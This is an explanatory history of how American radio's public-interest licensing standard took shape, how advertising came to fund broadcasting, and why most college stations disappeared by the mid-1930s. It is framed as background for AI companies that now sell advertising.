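# How broadcasting lost its public-interest mission, and what that teaches about deploying commercial AI

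## What was broadcasting's public-interest mission?

Regular radio broadcasting began in the United States in about 1920. Within a few years, officials, educators and many people in the radio trade were saying that it should inform and educate the public as well as entertain it. Congress wrote part of this goal into the Radio Act of 1927, and since then stations have had to serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" to hold a licence. Lawyers call this rule the public interest standard. By about 1930, advertising was paying for American radio, while Britain and other countries built public broadcasters, which have a legal public mission and are funded wholly or largely by public money. This history is relevant to AI because some of the companies behind AI assistants (such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) now sell advertising too.

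People who say that American broadcasting lost its mission may mean an ideal that Hoover and others stated in speeches and resolutions, stations' legal duty, or the programmes that stations aired. The ideal and the legal duty are well documented. There is less evidence about the programmes, and it gives little support to the idea of a lost educational age, because schools and colleges always owned only a minority of stations.

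### Why radio needed licences

A station transmits on a particular frequency, and listeners tune their receivers to that frequency to hear it. Engineers call the whole range of radio frequencies the spectrum. Suppose two stations 60 miles apart both use 1,000 kilocycles (now called kilohertz), and each gives good reception up to 50 miles away. A household halfway between them hears a sermon from one and a dance band from the other at the same time. It probably also hears a whistle, because the two transmitters rarely hold exactly the same frequency and the loudspeaker reproduces the small difference as a tone. Neither owner can fix this interference alone, and if one raises power, the other's listeners get worse reception.

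The usual way to prevent interference between stations on the same frequency is to keep them far apart. In February 1922 Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called the first of four national radio conferences, and its members proposed how great that distance should be. Private stations with a normal range of 50 miles were to be 150 miles apart, according to the Radio Service Bulletin's *Report of Department of Commerce Conference on Radio Telephony* (1922). The two stations' ranges account for only 100 of those miles. The other 50 are a margin, needed because a signal too faint to enjoy can still interfere with another. For the stations of universities and other public institutions, which were to have a range of 250 miles, the members proposed a separation of 750 miles.

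This spacing uses up frequencies quickly. By 1925 the broadcasting band ran from 550 to 1,500 kilocycles, enough for about 95 channels spaced ten kilocycles apart. Hoover told the fourth conference that 89 were available. Those channels had to hold 578 stations, and more than 175 applications were waiting, according to the Department of Commerce's *Proceedings of the Fourth National Radio Conference* (1926).

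Somebody therefore has to decide who transmits, and where. That decision takes effect through a broadcast licence, a government permit to use a frequency for a fixed term, usually with limits on power and sometimes on hours. The holder must apply to renew the licence when the term ends, and does not own the frequency. In *Radio Gets A Policeman* (2025), a recollection republished long after his death, Hoover wrote that a good many early broadcasters insisted on a title to their channels as private property, which he thought would create "a monopoly of enormous financial value". He compared the channels to navigable waterways, which ships use but the public owns. In a 1945 radio address, reproduced in part in Schwartz's *Hoover and the Growth of Radio* (2026), he listed public ownership of the channels first among the principles of the 1922 conference and private operation of the stations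 second.

### The bargain in the Radio Act

For most of the 1920s the government had very little power to enforce any of this. Hoover's department issued licences under a 1912 law written for ships and telegraphy. When a New York newspaper called on him to enforce the rules against radio advertising, his assistant replied that no federal authority existed to suppress advertising or interfere with programmes. Dempsey's *The American System*, a study of Hoover's correspondence on the subject, quotes the letter. Even the department's control over frequencies depended largely on stations' consent. In 1926 a Chicago station owned by Zenith moved to a frequency the department had not assigned it, and a federal judge ruled in the company's favour. Congress passed the Radio Act in February 1927 and gave licensing to a new five-member Federal Radio Commission (FRC). The Federal Communications Commission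 (FCC) replaced it in 1934 and inherited the public interest standard.

A frequency can carry only one station in an area, so a government that licenses one applicant shuts out all the others. Under the public-interest standard, the successful applicant gets the frequency for free, though it can be worth a great deal of money, and in return owes some service to the public, including the people who were refused. Under this trustee model, the station holds its frequency much as a trustee holds property for someone else. Brookings' *90 years later, the broadcast public interest standard remains ill-defined* describes the standard as a compromise, reached after free speech advocates and the industry had argued over who should control what went on the air. The industry had fought off a common carrier rule, which would have required stations to sell time to anyone who could pay.

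Scarcity alone does not lead to that bargain, since land is also scarce and governments sell it. In 1925, one committee of the fourth conference observed that a long licence resembled a valuable franchise and proposed annual fees of $25 to $5,000 for the use of frequencies. Congress could also have chosen common carriage or state-run stations. It asked for service instead of money, and whether that was a good trade depends on how much service the public could get from broadcasters.

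The industry also supported a standard of this kind. At the 1925 conference the National Association of Broadcasters, the stations' trade body, proposed its own test for a licence, "convenience and necessity", a phrase from the regulation of railways and utilities. It wanted "due consideration" for existing stations and the services they had established. Committees of the conference added that the department should license no new stations until the number had fallen, and that licences should run for five years with preference at renewal. These proposals could be presented as service to listeners, but they also protected firms already on the air. Hoover warned the same meeting against freezing the present users in their favoured positions regardless of the service they gave.

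Later officials recognized both purposes. *The Public Interest Standard in Television Broadcasting*, by the Advisory Committee on Public Interest Obligations of Digital Broadcasters, names two general goals of federal oversight: the commercial development of the industry and the educational and informational needs of the public. The FCC has repeatedly declined to define the standard concretely, so it has never been clear what the standard requires when those goals conflict. Krasnow and Goodman (1998), one of them from the broadcasters' own association, titled their article *The "Public Interest" Standard: The Search for the Holy Grail*.

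### What Hoover and the conferences promised

At the opening of the 1922 conference, Hoover made his best-known statement on the subject, calling it inconceivable that so great a possibility for service should be "drowned in advertising chatter". He was objecting to intrusive selling, though the line is often read as a rejection of all commerce. He listed "vital commercial purposes" among the things worth saving, alongside news, entertainment and education, and in the same speech he remarked that many merchants would provide entertainment if they could slip in a word about the next remnant sale. He also rejected a licence fee, the charge on households with a receiver that Britain came to use to pay for the BBC.

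The conference went further than he did. Its members resolved that radio was a public utility and that the federal government should regulate it in the public interest. They ranked government stations first for licences, then those of public institutions such as universities, then private stations, and last "toll" stations, which rented out airtime. They recommended banning direct advertising entirely and limiting indirect advertising to the station's call letters and the name of the organisation responsible for the programme. The reason they gave was that they had struggled to find frequencies even for services in general demand, and expected advertising to need many more. But they let toll broadcasting develop "naturally under close observation", and radio advertising grew out of it.

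By the third conference, in October 1924, Hoover was describing radio as something close to a public trust. In the address printed in the Department of Commerce's *Recommendations for Regulation of Radio* (1924), he said that radio had become a public utility and "a great agency of public service", and that those present were obliged to see it devoted to "real service". He warned that if a president's speech became "the meat in a sandwich of two patent medicine advertisements", there would be no radio left. He put the running cost of American broadcasting at $10 million a year, with no substantial income, and said he knew of no practical way to collect payment from listeners. He had therefore ruled out both direct advertising and listener fees without finding an alternative. Dempsey argues that Hoover, who disliked both commercialism and government control, waited for a solution until advertising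 had taken hold. The letters support this reading, since Dempsey found several from listeners who asked for a licence fee and none opposing one.

A year later, Hoover stated the principle even more strongly, telling the fourth conference that the ether was "a public medium" and that its use "must be for public benefit". The delegates agreed that service to the listener should be the basis for the privilege of broadcasting. But they retreated on advertising, replacing the absolute ban of 1922 with a resolution that the conference "deprecates" the use of radio for direct sales effort, and they asked the government to leave the matter to the industry. They also withdrew the claim that stations were public utilities. A utility must by law accept supervision of such things as its rates, and the committee on legislation held that station owners had never dedicated their property to public use in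 that sense.

The change in who attended probably explains part of this. The thirteen invited members of the first conference were mostly officials, engineers and professors, and none was listed as a delegate of a commercial station or a manufacturer. About 500 people came to the fourth. Its advertising committee included W. E. Harkness of AT&T, the telephone company whose New York station had pioneered toll broadcasting. Harkness had told the previous conference that listeners did not mind hearing that someone had paid for a programme. None of these resolutions was binding, and the 1922 ban was advice to a Secretary who had no power to carry it out.

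Some listeners shared the officials' hopes. One in Columbus, Georgia, wrote to Hoover in 1923 that radio could be the quickest means of "uplifting humanity", and imagined a set in every schoolhouse in the country, with old and young gathered round it for an hour or two of lectures, music and sermons. Some of the promises also served the interests of those who made them. *The Freedom of the Air*, an article in The Nation that put the industry's case, predicted "light, education, and entertainment" in the remotest home, then argued against any tax on listeners.

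### Who owned the stations

The number of stations rose from 60 at the end of 1921 to 312 by the following May, as Early Radio History's *May 31, 1922 Broadcast Station List* shows, and then to more than 500 in 1923. Three counts give an idea of who was behind them. Barnouw, in *Tower in Babel*, a history of early American broadcasting, gives figures for some groups of owners in January 1923. Hoover presented his department's count in October 1924, and a magazine made its own at about the same time, in Radio Broadcast's *Who Owns Our Broadcasting Stations?*

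| Owner | January 1923 | October 1924 | Magazine count, 1924–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio makers, dealers and allied firms | not given | 196 | 235 |
| Schools, colleges and universities | 72 | 85 | 92 |
| Newspapers and other publishers | 69 | 41 | 42 |
| Department stores and similar shops | 29 | 39 | not separate |
| Churches and religious bodies | 12 | 35 | 31 |
| All stations | not given | 530 | about 550 |

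In the two later counts, educational stations made up roughly a sixth of the total, though the counts use different categories and the department's leaves about 110 stations unclassified. Schools owned only four of the 57 "class B" stations, which used 500 watts or more and reached a wide area.

Radio manufacturers broadcast because nobody would buy a receiver if there were nothing to hear. Shops did it to bring in customers. Radio Broadcast magazine describes an electrical dealer in a Southern state who installed a 500-watt transmitter when he began to stock radio supplies. He paid a local newspaper reporter $20 a week to find unpaid performers and announce them, and charged the expense to advertising. Newspapers began broadcasting to learn whether radio threatened them, and many stopped once they had found out. A building-materials executive in one large city ran a station as a hobby. The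 magazine concluded that the vast majority of stations ran largely to advertise their owners' main businesses. In 1925, Hoover similarly called the desire for publicity "the basic motive and the financial support" of almost all broadcasting.

Hoover credited the colleges, along with churches and city stations, with "more altruistic motives", while the magazine supposed that colleges broadcast for the same reason they built strong football teams. Both may have been right about different colleges, but the agricultural ones had a better case than the joke suggests. State and federal governments already paid them to carry research to farmers, and in 1925 their spokesman, H. Umberger of Kansas State College, told the fourth conference that radio could deliver this material at almost no extra cost. He asked for specific provision within the broadcast band, and the committee on frequencies backed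 him.

None of this establishes what listeners heard hour by hour. In 1924 Hoover listed music, speeches, instruction, religion and political exhortation as regular programming, and a year later the conference's copyright committee noted an "insistent demand" from the public that music be the main part of it. Much of the talk was openly about merchandise. In a dissertation that covers the department-store stations, Arceneaux (2007) found that they built programmes around particular goods to draw buyers onto the sales floor. Arceneaux therefore objects to histories that present commercial radio as a decline from something purer. The ownership figures support this objection. American radio had commercial owners with commercial motives before it had a public interest standard, though few of them had yet found a way to make money from broadcasting itself.

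### Timeline, 1920 to 1996

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1920 | Westinghouse opens KDKA in Pittsburgh, which many historians count as the first broadcasting station |
| 1922 | Hoover calls the first national radio conference; AT&T begins toll broadcasting |
| 1925 | The fourth conference endorses public interest as the basis for a licence |
| 1926 | Zenith wins its case against the government; the Radio Corporation of America forms NBC, a national network |
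| 1927 | Congress passes the Radio Act and creates the FRC |
| 1934 | The Communications Act replaces the FRC with the FCC and keeps the standard |
| 1949 | The FCC adopts the Fairness Doctrine, which obliges stations to cover controversial issues and air contrasting views |
| 1967 | Congress creates the Corporation for Public Broadcasting to channel federal money to non-commercial stations |
| 1987 | The FCC abandons the Fairness Doctrine |
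| 1996 | The Telecommunications Act rewrites much of the 1934 law and leaves the public interest standard as it was |

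## How did advertising come to pay for American radio?

Most early American stations earned nothing. A shop, a newspaper or a radio maker paid the bills for as long as the publicity seemed worth the money, and many soon decided it was not. Of the 1,429 broadcasting licences granted between January 1922 and late 1925, only 562 were still active at the end of that period, according to Banning's *Commercial Broadcasting Pioneer* (1946). More than 40 per cent of the stations had closed within eighteen months of getting a licence, largely for financial reasons. The book describes in detail the scheme that solved the problem, AT&T's toll broadcasting, but it is partisan. Banning worked in AT&T's publicity department at the time, and the company helped to pay for the book.

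### Rising costs and no way to charge

A radio station in the 1920s could not limit its audience to people who paid, because anyone within range who owned a receiver could listen, and the station could not tell who they were. AT&T's research staff noticed this problem in July 1921, a year before the company opened its station. They judged it "impracticable to collect regularly on a service basis" and thought that only equipment sales could make broadcasting profitable. AT&T did not sell receivers to the public, so they concluded that it had no interest in the business.

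Meanwhile, broadcasting became more expensive. *Order Out of Chaos* (Weeks, 1962) found that some stations replaced their transmitters two or three times in their first five years. A first transmitter might cost a few hundred dollars and a later one several thousand. Performers who had come for the novelty began to ask for fees. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, which collects royalties for songwriters, demanded payment for the music, and station owners founded the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) to resist it. By November 1925, a good station cost more than $150,000 to build and often $100,000 a year or more to run, according to Hoover's address in the Department of Commerce proceedings.

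### AT&T's station for hire

AT&T's executives reasoned that whoever originated a broadcast should pay for it, just as the caller pays for a telephone call. They also had a practical motive, because more than sixty would-be broadcasters had asked for transmitters to use in New York City, where so many stations would have interfered with one another. A single station, rented by the quarter-hour, could serve them all. In February 1922 the company announced that it would provide no programmes of its own and would lease the station much as it leased long-distance wires to newspapers and banks. Its planners were already considering 38 such stations, joined by telephone lines.

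The station opened on 25 July 1922 as WBAY, charging $50 for a quarter of an hour in the evening and $40 in the afternoon. Nearly a hundred firms and individuals had enquired, but for a month none bought any time. Banning writes that customers took the low price to mean that radio could not be worth much to them. The station, by then called WEAF, later doubled its evening rate to $400 an hour. AT&T had also planned to provide no programmes, but nobody would tune in to a station that had nothing to offer, so it immediately had to supply entertainment itself. Several of its employees sang and played on the first evening programme.

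The first customer was the Queensboro Corporation, a property company. At 5.15 p.m. on 28 August 1922, it broadcast the first of a series of fifteen-minute talks about its apartment houses at Jackson Heights in New York. The talk would have cost $40 at the station's opening rate. Several thousand dollars of sales reportedly followed. The Tidewater Oil Company and American Express bought time in September, but after two months the station had sold only three hours of airtime in all, for $550.

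WEAF's rules partly explain the slow start. Speakers could not mention prices, offer samples or describe a package, even the colour of the tin. The managers feared that listeners who disliked a sales talk would blame the telephone company, and they required speakers to describe their talks in advance. One toothpaste programme waited several weeks while the station's manager and a salesman argued over whether the subject was too personal to broadcast.

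Advertisers who could not describe their goods attached their names to entertainment. The Happiness Candy Stores paid for a comedy duo called the Happiness Boys, and a ginger-ale company paid for the Clicquot Club Eskimos, a banjo orchestra introduced by sleigh bells and yelping dogs. This "indirect" advertising was meant to earn goodwill for the sponsor. It brought WEAF about 250 customers by the end of 1923, but the station lost more than $100,000 that year and again the next. In its first two years, toll broadcasting was still an experiment, and only one of several proposals for funding radio.

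### The other ways to pay

One proposal was a fee or tax on receivers. Gene Brown, a Boston newspaper editor, suggested ten national stations at a cost of $4.6 million a year, and a fee of $15 a set that he expected to raise $54 million. Hoover replied, as he usually did, that the fee would be hard to collect. Dempsey found a memo suggesting that Hoover's department had looked into a receiver whose use could be metered for a monthly charge, and in 1924 the BBC's chief engineer told the third radio conference that Britain's licence fee worked well enough despite some evasion. Hoover also distrusted any arrangement that gave the government power over programmes, and one of his assistants told a listener that the fee had stifled British radio. Dempsey thinks the department could probably have introduced a fee without much resistance. That seems optimistic, since a national tax would have needed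 an act of Congress, and the people who wrote to Hoover about radio were hardly representative of those who would have paid.

Others hoped that donations would pay for radio. In 1922 Radio Broadcast magazine suggested that rich citizens might endow stations as Andrew Carnegie had endowed libraries, but no donor came forward on that scale. The closest anyone came to testing the idea was the Radio Music Fund of February 1924. A committee of prominent New York music patrons asked WEAF's listeners for a dollar or more each to hire leading musicians, and AT&T offered free airtime. Money began to arrive, but the fund also drew objections. The manager of one rival station asked what the other 534 stations would get. A spokesman for another interest called the fund a clever way to have donors pay for stars to surround the telephone company's advertisements. One station manager doubted that people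 would pay for something they had a fair chance of getting free. The committee soon gave up and returned the contributions.

Banning calls the plan "fundamentally unsound", but the episode is weak evidence that listeners would not donate. The Federal Trade Commission had just accused AT&T and seven other companies of conspiring to monopolize radio, and much of the hostility to the fund was directed at AT&T, so an appeal from an independent station might have gone better.

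Some writers wanted cities to pay for radio, as they paid for schools and museums. New York built a municipal station, but few other cities did, probably because a city's taxpayers would have been paying for programs that people outside the city could hear for free.

The proposal with the most money behind it was a subsidy from the companies that made receivers. David Sarnoff, general manager of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), said in 1924 that each company should contribute a percentage of its sales, and he wanted a few very powerful stations to cover the country. Critics saw the powerful stations as a monopoly. A writer in Radio Broadcast pointed out another weakness in the plan, which was that a manufacturer is paid once for a set, but its owner expects programmes for years. A company that broadcast good programmes also helped its competitors sell receivers, so each company had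 a reason to leave the expense to others. RCA's New York station, WJZ, was spending more than $100,000 a year and earning nothing.

RCA could not sell airtime at first. AT&T maintained that a 1920 agreement, under which the large electrical companies shared their radio patents, gave it the sole right to broadcast for hire. AT&T later licensed other stations under its patents, and by the end of 1925 more than 300 could legally charge for airtime. Nearly 100 of them did, mostly at $50 or $100 an hour.

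Advertising was easier to start than any of these schemes. A listener fee required a law, and a levy on manufacturers required competitors to agree, but a station needed only a patent licence and a customer to begin selling time.

### Networks and national advertisers

A company that sold batteries or soap all over the country had limited use for an audience in one city. The National Carbon Company, maker of Eveready batteries, had been sending its performers from station to station, and its advertising agency noticed that battery sales rose wherever they appeared. A network could carry the performers to many cities without the travel. AT&T had the long-distance lines to connect stations, and Weeks argues that the 1924 election campaign, when stations across the country carried speeches, convinced businesses that connecting stations worked.

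That October the *Eveready Hour* went out over four linked stations, and within weeks over nine. By the spring of 1925 AT&T's network had 13 stations in 12 cities, whose surrounding areas held 48 per cent of the country's receivers. One sponsor committed to spending $61,000 a year on airtime and $47,000 on performers. That was roughly what Hoover said it cost to run one good station for a year, excluding construction. The stations also gained, because they were paid to carry sponsored programmes and paid a modest charge for unsponsored ones, which were generally better than they could produce alone. WEAF and its network expected their first operating profit, about $150,000, for 1925.

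AT&T then sold the business. An arbitrator had found that it had no exclusive right to broadcast for hire, and its president, Walter Gifford, thought a telephone company did not belong in entertainment. In 1926 RCA paid $1 million for WEAF and agreed to rent AT&T's wires. It formed the National Broadcasting Company (NBC) to run the network, and added a second, based on WJZ, at the start of 1927. According to Time's *Radio*, RCA had still hoped that network programmes would sell enough of its receivers to justify their cost, but other manufacturers took much of the benefit. Advertising made up for this, and NBC's gross sales rose from $3.8 million in 1927 to $8.8 million in 1928.

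NBC faced competition from the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS), which William Paley's family bought in September 1928. CBS took in $4.7 million in 1929, according to *Radio Nets' Grosses*, a compilation of network revenues. It also shows NBC's revenue growing by 40 per cent in 1930 and by a third in 1931. The compilation appears to leave out part of NBC's business, however, because its figure for NBC in 1929 is lower than the one *Time* gave for 1928.

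Individual industries show the same growth. Car and accessory companies, for example, spent $423,063 on network time in 1927 and $1.7 million in 1929, according to NBC (1933). Network advertising kept growing during the Depression. Between 1929 and 1932, spending on the national radio networks rose by 105 per cent, while newspapers' revenue from national advertisers fell by 38 per cent and magazines' by 44 per cent, according to NAB (1933).

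### How the limits gave way

The fourth radio conference could have set limits on advertising in 1925, while WEAF's network was becoming profitable. Hoover asked the delegates to distinguish unobtrusive publicity from the intrusive kind. Their advertising committee sorted advertising into direct, mixed and indirect. It found the first two objectionable to listeners but approved of programmes that merely built goodwill for a sponsor. The conference set no limit on the length or number of announcements and gave nobody the job of judging them. The NAB had told the delegates that no "specific regulation" of announcements was necessary, because an offensive one would create ill will and defeat its own purpose.

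Hoover similarly expected annoyed listeners to punish both the station and the advertiser, which would make government compulsion unnecessary. His address to the conference gave two reasons to doubt this. He said that a listener, unlike a newspaper reader, could not skip an advertisement and keep the rest, and that a station had little idea how many listeners it had or whether it was pleasing them. The conference's resolution gave a third, warning that objectionable publicity harmed other broadcasters too. A station that relaxed its standards therefore kept all of the extra revenue but bore only part of the resentment.

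Listeners also resented advertising less than Hoover expected. In 1925 Atwater Kent, a large maker of receivers, sent a questionnaire to 5,000 listeners. Of the 80 per cent who replied, only about a quarter thought there was too much advertising. The company had an interest in the result, since in October of that year it began sponsoring one of the most expensive programmes on the network. The listeners were also judging the mild advertising of 1925, so their answers do not show that they would have welcomed more.

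Radio advertising moved away from direct selling before returning to it. The Queensboro talks of 1922 were sales talks that left out prices. WEAF's managers then steered advertisers towards sponsored entertainment, and by 1924 its announcers were telling listeners that the Gold Dust Corporation, a maker of cleaning powder, was paying for the Gold Dust Twins. WEAF had forbidden sales arguments and descriptions of the package as well as prices, but the definition of direct advertising later narrowed. In 1930 NBC's president, Merlin Aylesworth, told a Senate committee that he opposed direct advertising. When a senator asked what he meant by the term, he answered, "I mean stating prices". The next year he announced that NBC would change its policy on prices too, in the interests of "the listener, the client and the broadcaster".

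A ban on advertising would have cost stations almost nothing in 1922, but by 1932 it would have taken away most of the networks' income. That year the Senate asked the Federal Radio Commission to investigate radio advertising. As Dempsey recounts, the commission replied that if the government limited sponsors to simple announcements, some would leave, and listeners would get fewer and worse programmes.

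Hoover came to regret the result, though not the decision to leave it to the industry. In his 1952 memoirs he complained that broadcasters had too often abandoned the dignified mention of a sponsor for "hucksters' tattle", pushed into the middle of programmes and dragged out at the end. In a passage that Radio Survivor reprints, he still called radio a "powerful educational force", and he said it had stimulated appreciation of good music but given ten times as many hours to the worst. He feared that listeners would eventually revolt and bring on much stronger government control. He proposed reviving the annual conferences and writing codes of ethics. But the NAB had already adopted a code in 1929, half of it about excessive advertising, and Dempsey observes that the original conferences had not prevented the excesses either.

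## Why did most educational stations disappear?

At the end of 1924, American schools, colleges and universities held about 100 broadcasting licences. Twelve years later they held 38. The common explanations are that the institutions ran out of money, that the Federal Radio Commission pushed them off the air, and that they lost a political fight for channels of their own.

*Education's Own Stations* (Frost, 1937) provides the best evidence. It traces every broadcasting licence granted to an educational institution from 1921 to 1936. For each licence that was lost, Frost asked people at the institution why, and checked their answers against government files. He worked for a council that wanted educators to use commercial stations instead of running their own, so he had some reason to stress the colleges' failings. However, the licence dates mostly come from official records.

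### Counting the losses

Frost counted 202 licences granted and 164 lost. The last two columns below are calculated from his yearly figures.

| Year | Granted | Lost | Held at end of year | Lost, as share of those held at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–22 | 74 | 7 | 67 | – |
| 1923 | 39 | 18 | 88 | 27% |
| 1924 | 38 | 24 | 102 | 27% |
| 1925 | 25 | 37 | 90 | 36% |
| 1926 | 10 | 8 | 92 | 9% |
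| 1927 | 6 | 8 | 90 | 9% |
| 1928 | 4 | 23 | 71 | 26% |
| 1929 | 1 | 13 | 59 | 18% |
| 1930 | 0 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1931–36 | 5 | 17 | 38 | 6% a year |

Of the 164 educational licences lost, 94 (57 per cent) were lost before 1927, while there was still no radio commission. Two-thirds of the 164 had lasted less than three years. Colleges lost licences no more often than other broadcasters in this period. On Banning's figures, only 39 per cent of all licences granted between 1922 and late 1925 were still active at the end of 1925, while educational institutions kept about half of theirs.

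These early losses hardly reduced the number of educational stations, because other institutions kept starting new ones. At the end of 1926 there were still 92 licences, not far below the peak. The number then fell, as the share lost each year rose from about 9 per cent in 1926 and 1927 to 26 per cent in 1928 and new grants almost stopped. The total number of stations in the country fell by only 10 to 17 per cent, from 732 when the commission took over to between 610 and 660 in 1934, while the number of educational licences fell by more than half over roughly the same years.

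Some colleges lost a licence and later received another. Of the 202 licences, 34 went to institutions that had already received one. Frost's list also includes automobile schools, wireless schools and a school of chiropractic. AMORC College in Tampa promised the government "general instruction on health, hygiene, civics, music, fine arts". According to Frost, it never tried to broadcast anything educational, and local civic bodies asked it to stop. Its licence was among the 23 lost in 1928.

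Other counts differ from Frost's. Robert McChesney, the historian whose 1993 book is the main modern account of the period, counted 128 college stations in 1925, 95 in 1927 and fewer than 50 by 1930, according to Campbell's review in *The Rise & Fall of Broadcast Reform*. His count starts higher than Frost's but ends at a similar number. *Tuning out education, Chapter 3*, from Current's history of the educators' campaign, reports that more than 20 educational stations had gone silent by the end of July 1930, whereas Frost records nine losses for the whole year.

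The Communications Act of 1934 cannot have destroyed most of the educational stations, because most had already gone. Frost's tables imply that 41 remained at the end of 1934 and 39 a year later. The widely repeated claim that the number fell from about 200 in 1934 to only 38 in 1935 is probably a misreading of his figures. An online history from MITH, a digital humanities institute at the University of Maryland, gives those numbers and attributes the fall to the Act. But 200 is Frost's total of all licences granted by the end of 1934, including those that had lapsed long before, and 38 is the number held on 1 January 1937.

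### What a station cost a college

Antioch College in Ohio opened a station in March 1923. Reception was poor, the audience was small, and college officials doubted that the results justified the expense. They had no money to pay performers or buy the new equipment the commission required. They closed the station in June 1927, renewed the licence for a few months in case a solution turned up, and then let it expire.

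Alabama's WAPI lasted longer and had much more support. It began in 1922, when a newspaper publisher gave a transmitter to the Alabama Polytechnic Institute, in the small town of Auburn. The staff broadcast for an hour a week and did not worry if they started ten minutes late. The novelty wore off, the equipment became obsolete, and the first licence lapsed in November 1924. The institute then bought a 1,000-watt transmitter as good as any in the South. From 1926 the station broadcast farm talks, market reports, music and football at noon from Monday to Saturday and on three to five evenings a week.

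The commission changed WAPI's frequency six times between June 1927 and November 1928, and finally made it share time with another station, KVOO. By then the institute was moving WAPI to Birmingham, the state's largest city, and raising its power to 5,000 watts. The city agreed to pay half the running costs, in practice up to $20,000 a year, and two other state colleges bought shares in the station. But in late 1931 the city, short of money itself, withdrew. When the colleges tried selling some airtime, other stations and newspapers complained about the competition. By 1932 many school salaries in Alabama were more than a year in arrears. That August the colleges leased the station to a private company, which gave them seven free hours a week. They used little of that time because they could not afford the telephone lines to carry their programmes to Birmingham.

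P. O. Davis, who had been involved with WAPI, concluded that a state college "is out of its place when it tries to operate a radio station" and should supply programmes to others instead. He also admitted that none of the three colleges had ever made proper provision for programmes, and that whoever was in charge of programmes had other duties. His experience is therefore better evidence about underfunded college stations than about college stations in general. The commission's changes must have been disruptive, but it had allowed WAPI more power than almost any other educational station, and the colleges stopped broadcasting because they lost the city's money.

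### How the commission reallocated the frequencies

The commission first tried to cut the number of stations on a large scale with General Order 32, issued on 25 May 1928. It notified 164 stations (by coincidence, the number of Frost's lost licences) that it did not find their renewal to be in the public interest. Each had to prove that it was at a hearing in Washington that July. Thirty-six made no case and lost their licences on 1 August. Some of these stations were probably already failing, and others may have been unable to afford the journey or a lawyer. In all, 62 stations disappeared. Most of the others survived, many with less power or a worse frequency.

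General Order 40, which took effect on 11 November 1928, reassigned frequencies across the whole broadcast band. The commission reserved 40 "clear" channels for high-powered stations that could reach distant listeners. It assigned 34 more to regional stations and the rest to low-powered local ones. Radio signals travel much further at night because they reflect off the upper atmosphere, so distant stations that can share a frequency by day may interfere with each other after dark. Many non-profit stations ended up sharing a frequency with a commercial station or broadcasting only in daylight, when most working adults could not listen. One pioneer college station was placed on a channel with 51 others, according to *Radio Channels for College Stations* (1931) in Education by Radio, a newsletter that campaigned for the colleges.

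Stations could also lose airtime they had already been allocated. Campbell notes that every three months one broadcaster could challenge another for its airtime, and the commission preferred stations with better equipment. WLWL, a New York station run by a Catholic order called the Paulist Fathers, had to share time with a station in Atlantic City that CBS soon bought. By 1929 the Atlantic City station was on the air for 110 hours a week and WLWL for less than 16.

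In a letter from early 1932, quoted in Current, the programme director of the University of Arkansas station blamed both the Depression and the commission for the station's troubles. The commission had given the station hours it could not use, and the station had leased all but half an hour a day to advertisers. He wrote that the commission could boast that it had never closed an educational station, because it merely "cuts off our head, our arms and our legs" and waited for a natural death.

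In its defence, the commission could point to its record on applications from educational institutions for better facilities. By January 1932 it had considered 81, granting 32 in full and 27 in part and refusing only ten, according to the debate in the Congressional Record (1934). But these figures leave out what the commission had taken away in its general reallocations, and stations that had already closed could not apply. The commission measured the facilities it had assigned in "quota units", which took account of power and hours. Educational institutions had 9.61 of the 444 units, or 2.2 per cent, although they held roughly 6 per cent of the country's licences.

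### "General" and "propaganda" stations

The commission explained its preferences most fully in a dispute between three Chicago-area stations that wanted time on the same channel. A group of utility companies owned one, WENR, through the Great Lakes Broadcasting Company. The others belonged to an agricultural broadcasting company and to Wilbur Glenn Voliva, a religious leader. The Federal Radio Commission's *Annual Report* (1929) includes its statement to the appeals court.

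When two stations had otherwise equal claims, the commission favoured the one with the longer record of continuous service, though a newer station could win by giving better service. The commission judged service from the listener's side. It compared a station to an electric company, which owes its customers good light but may choose who supplies its coal, and rejected the comparison with a telephone company, which must carry anyone's message. In its view, everyone within range was entitled to service, so a good station should offer a "well-rounded" programme of music, religion, education, news, public discussion and other things.

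A station that existed to spread one doctrine failed this test. The commission called such stations "propaganda" stations, but said it meant no insult. It reasoned that there were too few channels for every school of thought to have one, and that giving channels to only some would be unfair to the rest. The commission said it would not have licensed any propaganda station if the question had been new, at least not to have a clear channel to itself. Since many already existed, it would give them the less desirable positions. In a similar case, it refused better facilities to the Chicago Federation of Labor's station because Masons, Methodists and Baptists could all make the same demand.

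The commission accepted that an advertiser's station also served a private interest "in a sense", but replied that "without advertising, broadcasting would not exist". Yet advertising was not the only possible way to pay for broadcasting, since the licence fee was already supporting the BBC. The commission added that listeners could recognize an advertisement, whereas propaganda was hard to detect. It also held it against propaganda stations that they lacked the money and popularity to make good general programmes. A lack of money thus became a reason to give a station worse hours, which made it harder for the station to raise money.

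The commission wanted education on the air and did not describe colleges as propagandists, but its reasoning implied that education should be one item in a general station's schedule. At a panel reported in Broadband Breakfast's *From the Beginning, Politics Triggered Broadcasting* (2026), the historian Allison Perlman said that regulators saw educational groups, like labour unions, as serving narrow audiences. When New York City argued for its municipal station, the commission answered that a city had no better claim than a private company, although the first radio conference, in 1922, had recommended the opposite.

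### The campaign for reserved channels

Educators disagreed about whether they needed their own stations. The Payne Fund, a foundation set up by a wealthy Cleveland family, thought they did. In 1929 it paid for the Ohio School of the Air, a daily hour of lessons and short plays for classrooms, which more than 100,000 pupils in 22 states heard regularly. Ohio's legislature then gave $40,000 to continue it for two years. The programmes aired on the state university's station and on a large commercial one, so their success was evidence for educational programmes more than for separate stations.

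In the same year, the Secretary of the Interior, Ray Lyman Wilbur, appointed a committee on education by radio. As president of Stanford, Wilbur had seen the university's station fail for lack of funds. Current's *Tuning out education, Chapter 2* recounts that the committee's investigators recommended permanently reserving channels for education. Network executives on the committee objected that reserved channels were unnecessary because the networks were happy to cooperate, and the final report of February 1930 omitted the recommendation.

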